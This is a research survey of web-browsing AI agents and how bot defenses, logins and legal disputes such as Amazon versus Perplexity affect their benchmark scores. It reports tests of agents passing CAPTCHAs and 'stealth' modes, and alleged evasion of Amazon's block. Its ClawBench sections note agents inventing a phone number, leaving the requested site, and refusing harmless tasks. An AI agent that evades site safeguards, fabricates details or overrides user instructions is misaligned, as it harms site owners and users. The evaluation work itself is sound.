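Some defenses also analyze behavior. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, uses cursor movements, cookies and browsing history. A browsing agent produces at least some of these signals as it moves from page to page. A script has no cursor and may send a request to change an address without ever having opened the order. Scripts should therefore be easier to detect than browsing agents, but this is an inference, because Fayolle and colleagues didn't study behavior.

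If the shop still can't tell whether a visitor is a bot, it can issue a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a proof-of-work task. A proof-of-work task is a calculation that takes almost no computing time for one visitor but a lot for someone making millions of requests. A browser can display the CAPTCHA or run the calculation, but a plain script receives the challenge page instead of the data it requested.

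Finally, the shop has to confirm that the request comes from a signed-in customer, usually by checking a cookie. It may also ask for the password again before it accepts a new address. A browsing agent at least gets a page where someone can type the password. A script would need its own copy of the cookie, and a shop might treat a cookie that appears in different software as stolen. This is also an inference.

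When a site does have a usable API, its owner expects programs to call it, and an access token replaces most of these checks, so a Python call may be less likely to be blocked than a browser. Python calls, the hybrid agent's faster method, are therefore most reliable on sites like WebArena's and least reliable on sites without a usable API. If a site blocks the script, the agent can still return to its browser, but it has wasted a step and may have made the site more likely to block it again.

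### A test of agents against nine defenses

Fayolle and colleagues built ten small websites to measure what different defenses stop. One had no protection, seven had a single type of defense, and two combined several. Each site showed a clock, a menu and an identifier that changed with every visit. To succeed, a web agent had to get into the site and submit a three-field form along with the current identifier.

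In January and February 2026, the researchers tested 12 tools on these sites. Three were scripting tools that fetch pages without a browser, and three were programs that control a real browser with a fixed script. The other six were web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They ran some agents with several models or settings, for a total of 16 agent set-ups. The table counts how many tools or set-ups passed each defense.

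| Defense | What it does | Plain scripts (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Web agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks listed bots to stay away | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | Refuses software that gives a listed name | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Anubis | Sets a proof-of-work task | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | Checks the browser in the background | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Challenges suspicious traffic and blocks known AI crawlers | 3 | 3 | 13 |
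| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores each visit in the background | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo | Presents a CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combines four defenses | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter and all the Cloudflare defenses | Combines the listed defenses | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Human visitors passed all nine, but only three of the 16 agent set-ups did: OpenClaw with either of two models, and Claude for Chrome with one of two.

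The results for plain scripts support the idea that a site can refuse a Python call more easily than a click. None of the three scripts got past Anubis, Turnstile or reCAPTCHA v3, while at least ten agent set-ups passed each one. However, the scripts fetched ordinary pages, and nobody in this study sent requests to internal endpoints, which a site might protect more or less strictly.

All three plain scripts passed Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode, but this result probably overstates how well such scripts get past bot defenses, because they ran from university IP addresses that the researchers believe had a good reputation. A script running in a commercial data center could do worse.

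The counts also show only whether each set-up got through, so they aren't success rates. If an agent failed with the normal prompt, the researchers tried another that told it to change its approach when blocked, although they say this didn't improve results overall. Six of the 16 set-ups are versions of BrowserUse, so the set-ups aren't independent.

Some agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to make them harder to detect, but they often passed fewer defenses with it on. BrowserUse, running in the cloud with the model Sonnet 4.5, passed seven of the nine defenses in normal mode and four in stealth mode.

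Sites could also block many more agents than they do now. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on the network address, connection and browser fingerprint of each visit, and it correctly identified the tool, or a human visitor, 99.3% of the time. That accuracy would probably fall on real traffic, because the human visits all came from two of the researchers' computers and the classifier was trained on other visits by the same tools. Even so, an agent that gets past a site's defenses today may be blocked after their next update.

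### How common these defenses are

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four well-known bot-defense services (reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and hCaptcha) on the landing pages of popular websites. They found at least one on 35,786 of the 350,174 pages they could load, or about 10%.

The true share of sites with these defenses must be higher, because owners often put them on sign-up, sign-in and checkout pages, which the researchers didn't visit. Agents need those pages for many useful tasks. The count also leaves out defenses that a landing page's code wouldn't reveal, such as a block on certain network addresses.

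About two-thirds of the sites with a detected service used reCAPTCHA v3, which stopped six of the 16 agent set-ups in the test by Fayolle and colleagues. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle, and the site's owner decides how to use the score. The default threshold is 0.5, but an owner can choose a stricter one, so an agent with the same score on two sites can get into one and not the other.

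Ousat and colleagues also built their own test pages and tried eight browser agents on them. The main obstacle was the information each agent's browser and account presented to the defense, not the difficulty of a puzzle, so better reasoning about puzzles would not remove it.

None of these figures shows how often a web agent gets blocked on an ordinary website. The 10% is the share of sites with certain defenses, and many agents get past some of them. Fayolle and colleagues report results for each defense, but they didn't choose their nine configurations to match how often real sites use them.

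### What a login wall adds

Login walls affect some tasks much more than others. Finding airports near a university doesn't require an account, but submitting a merge request or changing a delivery address does.

A real site may require the user to create an account, confirm an email address or phone number, and enter a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. It may also end the session after a while and ask for some of this again. An agent without access to the user's inbox or phone can't complete these steps alone, even if it has the password and reads pages well.

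A login page that asks for a verification code doesn't have to end the task if the user is present. The user can sign in, enter the code and let the agent continue in the same browser, which may take only a minute. The same request would stop an agent working overnight, when nobody is there to enter the code.

Whether an agent starts signed in also depends on its scaffold. According to Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome can use the cookies already in the user's browser, so it may start out signed in. ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw keep cookies from one session to the next. Crawl4AI and BrowserUse start with a fresh browser by default, so their users may have to sign in for every task.

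A hybrid agent may need to log in twice, because signing in through the browser doesn't automatically sign in a Python script. On WebArena, the agent had credentials for both, but on a site that doesn't issue tokens, only the browser might have access to the account.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often web agents fail at login on real sites. The sites that Fayolle and colleagues built had no accounts. The best evidence is indirect and comes from WebArena, where Yang and colleagues had to restart some runs because logins had expired, and Lou and colleagues had to fix a login problem in WALT's code. Both problems occurred on sites with working accounts that the researchers controlled. Login failures are probably more common elsewhere, but these cases don't show by how much.

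### Permission and the Amazon dispute

An agent may be able to use a site without having permission. In the robots.txt test, for example, any tool can "pass" by ignoring the file. Scrapy was the only tool that failed, because it follows the file by default.

A site's terms of use can also forbid or restrict agents, and Amazon's terms have led to the most important US court case on the subject so far. Without a shopping API, an agent has to shop through Amazon's web pages, and Amazon objects to some agents doing that.

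The dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In its complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that its Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves. Amazon also alleges in the complaint that it put up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

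Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping tool in November 2025. Amazon argued that businesses should be able to decide whether to take part in shopping through other companies' apps. Perplexity replied that customers' login details stay on their own devices, as The Star's *Amazon sues Perplexity over 'agentic' shopping tool* (2025) reports. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see its advertising, which an agent ignores. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants.

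In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order on August 4. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win under either, because it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In September, the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider the decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*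 (2026).

The decision doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and the court says in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision also depends on how the assistant works. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the customer's computer, which then communicates with Amazon, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left open whether a company would be liable if its own servers contacted the site directly.

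If a hybrid agent clicks in the user's own browser, its traffic follows a path like the one in the Perplexity case, but if it runs Python on the provider's servers, those servers contact the site themselves. Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk. Running code on the provider's servers, which is easier for a site to refuse, may therefore also be harder to defend in court, although no court has ruled on a hybrid agent of this kind.

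In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords.

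On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies more on contract law. On December 1, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Whether a block counts as the agent's failure

One could argue that a blocked attempt gives no evidence about an agent's competence. When Amazon blocks Muse, the attempt doesn't test whether Muse can find the right product or fill in an address. The same agent might succeed the next day if Amazon and Muse's developer reached an agreement. On this view, a benchmark that counts blocks as failures partly measures business relations, so its scores can change even if the agents stay the same.

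If a site blocks an agent that was asked to change a delivery address, the user still has the old address, even if the agent would have succeeded on a site that didn't block it. Blocked attempts therefore have to count as failures when testing whether a WebArena score predicts what users will get on real sites.

Both arguments are right, but they concern different quantities, so it helps to measure each separately. The reach rate is the share of attempts in which the agent gets far enough into the site to try the task. Multiplying it by the agent's success rate on those attempts gives the overall success rate. An agent that reaches 60% of its tasks and completes half of those succeeds 30% of the time, while one that reaches 90% and completes 40% of those succeeds 36% of the time. The second agent is more useful here despite being less competent, but WebArena would rank it below the first.

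It isn't always easy to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked skill or because the site blocked it. Claude for Chrome, running Opus 4.5, found the right place to click on the Prosopo CAPTCHA but failed to click it, which is a failure to operate the page even though it happened at a bot defense. Turnstile never refused ChatGPT Agent outright but left the page "verifying" indefinitely, which someone reading the log might mistake for a slow website. A hybrid agent can also get itself blocked by sending a Python request to a site that would have accepted a click.

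Counting every block as a failure also rewards agents for getting into sites whose owners don't want them there. Under that rule, Scrapy would have scored better if it had ignored robots.txt. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only sites that their browser software could access, but a score from such a test applies only to sites that don't block the agent.

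## What tests on live websites show

GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks on WebArena Verified. On live websites, its scores range from 6.5% on ClawBench, where agents place orders and fill in applications, to 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, where they mostly look things up.

These live tests measure browsing, and none of them compares an agent with and without API access.

### How ClawBench tests tasks that change something

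*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, with the sites' logins and bot defenses left in place. The tasks involve submitting something, such as an order, a job application or a review. The researchers excluded tasks that only involve looking something up, need a real payment they couldn't safely stop, or always require a phone code or a government ID.

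A test like this could leave behind hundreds of real orders and applications. To prevent that, a person first completes each task and identifies the final browser request, which would place the order or submit the application. When an agent triggers a matching request, software attached to the browser saves the request's contents and blocks it from reaching the site. Earlier searches, sign-ins and page loads still go through. When people completed the 153 tasks, the software blocked the right request every time.

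The protection covers only that one request, so an agent that went to a different site could in principle make a real submission. Zhang and colleagues checked 464 other suspicious requests and found no real submissions among them.

All eight models ran in OpenClaw, where they could navigate, click, type and scroll. The prompt required them to do everything in the browser and banned scripts, command-line tools and direct API calls. Each run started with an empty browser profile and had a 30-minute limit. The agent had a fictional user's personal details, a working email account and a fake credit card.

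| Model | Success rate | Median browser actions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

Sixty-eight of the tasks were not completed by any model, and no task was completed by all eight. These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better. In July, Steel, the vendor that also runs a WebArena leaderboard, still listed Sonnet 4.6 first.

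GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how well it browses. In at least half of its runs, the browser sent no web requests, so the agent never opened the site. GPT-5.4 also ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks because of safety policies. Such refusals may explain part of this, but the model may also have worked badly with OpenClaw.

### How reliable the ClawBench scores are

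A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each run by comparing it with the human's run. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's own runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

The judge and the human reviewers did not agree on a single successful run by GPT-5.4. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on all 23. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs, the reviewers passed 53, and they agreed on 47 of those passes. The judge's overall success rates therefore look reasonable for both models, but its individual verdicts on GPT-5.4 are unreliable.

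The rules also allow an agent to pass without reaching the final request, for example if it does everything correctly up to a phone check. The success rates add up to 215 passes, but the software caught a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, so the judge must have based at least 104 passes on other evidence.

### Why agents failed on ClawBench

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures in detail. Some had more than one cause.

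| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot defense | 8 | Turnstile rejected the browser on Zotero |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 | The agent left a car listing on AutoTrader unfinished |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | The agent signed in to Instacart but never reached the checkout |
| Wrong product | 4 | The agent chose a different pack of chicken nuggets on DoorDash |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 | The agent took 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out |
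| Invented details | 2 | The agent made up a phone number for a charity form |

Bot defenses caused a lot of trouble even though OpenClaw passed all nine defenses in the test by Fayolle and colleagues. Site owners can make familiar defenses stricter, and real sites also use services that were not in that test. Zillow, for instance, required GLM-5 to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. The agent identified the obstacle, failed to get past it, and moved to another rental site, although the user had asked for Zillow.

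The agents were also easy to tell apart from people. They typed with 3 to 16 milliseconds between keys, compared with 191 to 271 for human users, and their mouse pointers didn't move across the page. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether sites blocked agents because of these differences, but a site that checks behavior could easily detect them.

The second most common cause is that the run ends before the agent finishes the task, which is unrelated to access. On a skincare shop's website, Sonnet 4.6 put the right kinds of product in the cart and opened the checkout, but its run ended in under three minutes, while it was still typing the address.

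The DoorDash failure is partly the judge's mistake. The user asked for a 20-piece box of nuggets, and the agent added one, but the judge counted this as an error because the human in the reference run had ordered two 10-piece boxes. A reference run can evidently mislead the judge about what the user wanted, though the agent would have failed here anyway because it didn't complete the checkout.

### The drop from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

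By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues suspected that these scores were too high and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025).

Most of the benchmark's tasks are adapted from older datasets, and 75 are new ones written for popular sites. The benchmark excludes unclear and outdated tasks, as well as tasks on sites with strong bot protection. In the original test, each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run.

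The table compares these results with the WebVoyager scores that Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, collected from developers' publications.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Part of the drop came from harder tasks. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and did nothing else on the site. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

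Grading also played a part. Browser Use's developers used an automatic grader on their WebVoyager runs, then reviewed by hand only those it hadn't marked as successes. According to Akkil and colleagues, this favors higher scores because nobody checks for runs wrongly marked as successes.

Browser Use scored 59 points lower on one of these benchmarks than on the other, even though both use live websites. A gap that large between WebArena and a live benchmark could therefore arise without any difference in APIs.

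Most of Operator's failures were ordinary browsing mistakes. Errors with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of failures, and navigation errors another 19.6%. This is to be expected, since the researchers had removed the sites with the strongest defenses against bots.

### Newer scores on Online-Mind2Web

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran the same models in two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 with SeeAct ranked first on the project's *Online Mind2Web* page, at 42.3%. With Browser-Use, the same model scored 32.0%, according to the page *GPT-5 Medium (August 2025)*. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher with Browser-Use (40.0%, on the *Browser Use* page) than with SeeAct (36.7%, on the *SeeAct* page).

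The best of these runs scored lower than Operator had in April 2025, although GPT-5 was a newer model than Operator's. The scaffold is one likely reason, since Operator was a finished product built for browsing, while SeeAct dates from early 2024.

Much higher scores appeared in 2026. The table combines the project's best result with scores from Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* and Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* page.

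| Agent or model | Score | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with SeeAct | 42.3% | Kapoor and colleagues' own run |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | Human evaluation reported by Yutori, which has its own web agent |
| ABP with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | Probably self-reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | Probably self-reported |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Probably self-reported |

Steel gathers scores from different sources, which don't all use the same kind of grader. The benchmark's automatic grader, WebJudge, matches human judgments on about 85% of runs. When Xue and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, it gave Operator 71.8%, about ten points too high, but with o4-mini it gave 58.3%, three points too low. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* puts the typical error at 6 to 10%, but the company sells human evaluation, so it benefits if developers distrust automatic graders.

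Even if the three highest scores were ten points too high, the correct scores would still be above 80%, so browsing agents have probably improved a great deal on these tasks since 2025. But the tasks have been public throughout, so developers could have tuned their agents to them. An independent run would be more convincing.

### A live test that bans API shortcuts

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge. Each task gives the agent a starting page on a live website and a question, such as what a country scored on a particular index. The agent must find the answer through the site's own pages. The rules forbid search engines, stored answers and searching through data APIs. The organizers ran each entry on 100 hidden tasks, checked the answers and reviewed the agent's actions by hand.

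Han submitted four versions over five days, all using Claude Opus 4.6. They scored 31.0, 41.0, 46.0 and finally 57.0 out of 100. The first version ran out of time after 79 tasks, and about seven of the ten points gained by the second came from finishing more tasks. Other improvements included better tools for reading pages, a fix for clicks inside embedded frames, and a higher step limit.

An earlier fix, made before the first submission, shows how much a scaffold can distort a model's apparent ability. The model's programming interface shrank each screenshot before the model saw it, but the scaffold applied the model's coordinates to the full-sized page, so every click landed too far up and to the left. The corrected version completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8, but it also included other changes.

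An early version of Han's agent could open any web address. In 70 practice tasks, it queried data APIs directly on 18 and visited search engines on 21. These shortcuts produced 58% of its correct answers. Han then removed its ability to open arbitrary addresses, as the rules required.

The challenge is relevant to hybrid agents because it shows that a model with enough freedom can find and use data endpoints on some live sites. But many of its sites, such as statistical portals, exist to publish data. An agent would probably find fewer useful endpoints on a site for booking haircuts.

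### How live tests score blocked attempts

The live tests treat a blocked agent in different ways.

| Test | What happens when a site blocks the agent |
|---|---|
| ClawBench | The agent fails if it can't solve a CAPTCHA |
| Online-Mind2Web | Sites with strong bot protection aren't in the test |
| Emergence WebVoyager | A person may solve the CAPTCHA, or the agent may try again |
| WebRetriever Challenge | The agent can't restart the task, so it normally fails |

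Han's practice tasks show how much a score can depend on whether unreachable sites count as failures. Han's network couldn't reach 16 of the 100 sites, for reasons the paper doesn't specify. The agent answered about 55 tasks correctly, counting the best result for each task across all versions. That is 55% if the unreachable sites count as failures and about 65% if they are excluded. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one with the other would mistake the ten-point difference for an improvement.

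Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published WebVoyager results and found that developers had counted CAPTCHAs and rate limits as failures in three of them. The researchers couldn't determine how developers had counted them in the other eight.

Developers also removed different tasks. Browser Use's developers left out 55 that they considered impossible, although Akkil and colleagues say many were just difficult. The agent scored 89% on the remaining 588 tasks. If it had failed all 55, it would have scored about 81% on the full benchmark.

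Location also matters, because sites can show different pages in different countries. Only three of the 11 results included a location, which was India for two and the United States for one.

To make scores comparable, Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark to 535 tasks and wrote common rules. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. The agent may try again after an outage or a block, but not after its own mistake or a bug in its software. It must use the website named in the task. Two people judge the result using written criteria.

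Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original benchmark. Harder tasks and clearer criteria are the more likely reasons for the drop. Stricter treatment of CAPTCHAs can't explain it, because the new rules are lenient about blocks. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes the competing Agent-E, but the score they measured for Operator is close to the 61.3% Xue and colleagues found on Online-Mind2Web.

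Akkil and colleagues argue that expecting agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own is unrealistic and ethically problematic. That is a good reason not to treat CAPTCHAs as a test of skill, but their score then applies only to agents that have a person available to solve them.

None of these tests reports a reach rate, but the ClawBench failures allow a rough estimate of how much bot defenses lowered Sonnet 4.6's success rate. The agent failed 102 tasks. If the 26 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined are typical, bot defenses contributed to about 31 of them. Excluding those 31 would raise the success rate from 33% to about 42%, and also excluding the failures at login and sign-up would raise it to about 50%. With such a small sample, these numbers could easily be off by ten points or more, but they suggest that Sonnet 4.6 would still have failed many tasks on sites it could access.

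### What live scores say about hybrid agents

None of the tests above ran the same hybrid agent on both WebArena and live sites, with and without its APIs, which would be the obvious way to measure transfer. ClawBench and the WebRetriever Challenge ban direct API calls, and the agents that Xue and colleagues tested used the sites through their web pages.

If a hybrid agent scores lower on a live test than on WebArena, missing APIs may not be the reason, because the tasks, websites, defenses and graders also differ. Xue and colleagues cite a sample of WebArena runs in which human reviewers judged that GPT-4o had succeeded 42.3% of the time, while WebArena's own checks passed 25.6%. An agent could therefore score higher on a live benchmark with human judges just because they accept more of its work.

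An agent can score higher on live sites than on a benchmark. Without learned tools, Zheng and colleagues' agent scored 22.6% on WebArena but 40.2% on four live sites that didn't block it.

The scaffold can also hide a difference between live and test sites. Using only browsing, GPT-5 scored 36.5% to 52.9% on WebArena in three scaffolds and 32.0% to 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web in two others. These ranges overlap, so comparing one score from each could suggest a large drop, almost no drop or a gain.

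If GPT-5.4 really completes 93% of Online-Mind2Web's live-website tasks by using the pages, an API could raise its score by at most seven points, though it might still save time. Strong browsing can therefore make up for a missing API when the task is to find something and the site doesn't block the agent.

Agents have much more room to improve on ClawBench than on WebArena. A usable API might also help there in a way it can't on WebArena, because an access token could let the agent avoid the bot defenses and logins that played a part in up to half of Sonnet 4.6's sampled failures. The API advantage on real sites could then be larger than the 13 points GPT-5 gained on WebArena. This is an inference, and it applies only to sites that offer such an API. A hybrid agent's success could therefore vary more from site to site than its WebArena scores suggest.

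Being able to run code may not help much on sites without a usable API. In one ClawBench task, agents had to set up a poll on the scheduling site Doodle. GPT-5.4 had trouble with the calendar, tried about a dozen JavaScript workarounds and gave up. Qwen 3.5 switched the calendar to month view, clicked the dates and completed the task.

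## How to measure transfer to unseen sites without APIs

An experiment to measure how a missing API affects an agent's performance would have two stages. In the first, researchers would remove API access piece by piece on WebArena's own sites. In the second, they would run the same agent on websites new to its developers, some with a public API and some without.

Until someone runs such an experiment, existing scores allow a rough projection. The hybrid agent with GPT-5 would score about 31% on a mix of real sites, compared with 49.9% on WebArena.

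### Removing API access piece by piece

Lou and colleagues have tested conditions close to the two extremes of the first stage, full API access and no API access. Testing three conditions in between would show which part of the access matters.

| Condition | Documentation | Access token | API calls from code | Python notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full API | Yes | Yes | Accepted | Yes |
| No documentation | No | Yes | Accepted | Yes |
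| No token | Yes | No | Accepted if public | Yes |
| API blocked | No | No | Refused | Yes |
| GUI only | No | No | Impossible | No |

The drop in score from "full API" to "no documentation" shows how much the manual helps. GitLab's manual is public, so a model may have learned parts of it in training and be able to call endpoints without being given their documentation. The forum is a better check because it had no manual until GPT-4o wrote one for Song and colleagues. A model that does well without documentation on GitLab but not on the forum would probably do poorly on an unfamiliar site too.

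Without a token, the agent can still read public data through the API, such as the commits of a public project. Its performance should drop mostly on tasks that change something or need private data.

The drop in score from "full API" to "API blocked" is the total value of the API. The further drop from "API blocked" to "GUI only" is the value of running code on a site without an API.

Removing the API documentation isn't enough if the model has memorized the endpoints, so the server has to reject the calls. But a site's own pages may use the same endpoints, so rejecting every request could break them. Researchers could run the notebook in a separate container and reject only the API requests that come from there. They would also have to stop the agent from opening API addresses in the browser, which Han's agent did until Han removed that ability.

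Kerboua and colleagues have a good method for resetting the sites. They start a fresh copy of the website for every task and sign in through its pages, so nothing left over from one run affects the next.

The scoring must accept a correct result whether the agent used an API or the browser. A useful starting point is WebArena Verified, the revised benchmark on which *Environment Maps* (2026) tests agents. According to that paper, the benchmark checks a recording of the browser's network traffic and sorts tasks into retrieving information, changing something and navigating to a page. In preliminary tests, checks written separately for each task, like those of the original WebArena, had wrongly passed some runs. For a hybrid agent, the recording should also include the notebook's traffic, to show whether an API call or a click completed each task. Song and colleagues' counts of methods can't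 show this. Navigation tasks need a separate score, because an API call can't leave the browser on the right page.

Before the runs, evaluators should also mark which tasks the endpoints can help with. If API access raises the score just as much on the other tasks, something besides the API is causing the gain.

Steiner and colleagues have already changed the interface while keeping the sites and tasks the same, so this kind of comparison is practical.

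### Keeping the model, scaffold and step budget fixed

A change of scaffold can hide the effect of an API. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna in five scaffolds on the same 152 tasks, and the model's scores ranged from 59.2% to 79.6%. That 20-point range is larger than the 13.4 points GPT-5 gained from APIs on WebArena.

The format in which an agent calls the same functions can also affect its score. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares MCP with a command line while keeping the agent's capabilities equal. With MCP, Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, but 4.9 points higher on WebShop, a simulated shop. If one condition used Python requests and another used MCP functions, the experiment would mix the effect of the calling format with the value of the API.

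A fair step budget is harder to set. One step of code can replace many browser steps, so a tight limit makes APIs look better than they are. Kerboua and colleagues allow 50 browser actions per task. On ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser tool calls in its successful runs, so a limit of 50 would have cut off more than half of them.

Step counts aren't comparable across scaffolds either. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 7.8 steps per task in one of Emelyanov and colleagues' scaffolds and 131.7 in another, although it finished sooner in the second. The experiment should therefore use one scaffold, a step limit that few successful browsing runs reach, and the same time and cost caps in every condition.

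The comparisons above use a single agent, so they can't show whether WebArena scores predict scores elsewhere, which is also part of transfer. To test this, the researchers would need to repeat both stages with several models, changing nothing else, and check whether the models rank in a similar order on WebArena and elsewhere.

### Testing on unseen sites

The second stage needs sites that the agent's developers haven't used for tuning. The researchers could draw them at random from categories such as shops, forums and booking services, leave out sites from public benchmarks, and keep the list private until the runs finish. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, testing only on websites left out of its training set. It is harder to guarantee that a model has never seen a site in training.

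The evaluator then has to check whether each site has a usable API and match the tasks by type. If the sites with usable APIs mostly provide information and the others mostly take bookings, the comparison will measure the difference between looking something up and filling in a form. A better match would pair cancelling a booking on a site with a usable API with cancelling one on a site without.

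| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same sites with and without API access | The value of a real site's API |
| Browsing on sites with an API and on sites without one | Whether sites without APIs are harder to browse |
| The same sites with defenses on and off | The cost of bot defenses |
| The same sites with the agent signed in beforehand or starting at the login page | The cost of the login wall |
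| Browsing on WebArena and on unseen sites, with defenses off | How well browsing skill carries over |

Only the site's owner can turn the defenses off, perhaps by letting traffic from the test machines through. If the owner agrees, researchers can run the same task with and without the defenses, keeping everything else the same. Owners who agree may run sites that are easier for agents than average, so their results shouldn't be taken to represent all sites.

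Tasks that place orders or submit forms need protection against real side effects. ClawBench intercepts the final browser request, but it also bans scripts. A hybrid agent could send the order from Python, so the interception would have to cover the notebook's traffic too. Test accounts from the site's owner would be safer.

The researchers should also record how far each run gets, because the reach rate depends on it. Zhang and colleagues sorted all 1,224 of their runs by the furthest stage reached. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation but didn't submit. Those runs count as failures of competence because the agent had reached the site, while a run that ended at a CAPTCHA on the first page counts as a failure of access.

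### A rough projection from existing scores

A simple formula combines the quantities that the experiment would measure:

expected success = r[c h + (1 − c) b]

Here r is the reach rate, c is the share of tasks on sites with a usable API, h is the hybrid agent's success rate on those sites, and b is its success rate by browsing. GPT-5's WebArena scores give h = 49.9 and b = 36.5. If c = 0.2 and r = 0.8, the expected success rate is 0.8 × (0.2 × 49.9 + 0.8 × 36.5), or about 31%.

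The values of c and r are illustrative. The 18% figure for popular sites in Neumann and colleagues' survey is only a rough guide to c, and nobody has measured r on a representative set of sites.

With these values, the agent scores about 19 points lower than it does on WebArena. Removing the API from 80% of the tasks lowers the score by 11 points, and blocked attempts lower it by another 8.

A single reach rate is a simplification, because sites often treat code and browsers differently. If a share k of code calls reach sites with an API, and a share g of browser attempts reach the other sites, the formula becomes c k h + (1 − c) g b.

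| Reach by code (k) | Reach by browser (g) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 21% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 27% |

The browser's reach matters about three times as much as the code's, because 80% of the tasks are on sites without a usable API. The estimate in the last row is too pessimistic if the agent can return to the browser after a site blocks its code. The result would then be about 31%.

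An agent could also lose more by trying scripts on sites that don't allow them than it gains from APIs. Under the formula, if those attempts lowered the browser's reach from 0.8 to 0.7, the agent would lose 2.9 points, while all the APIs together add only 2.1 in the 31% example.

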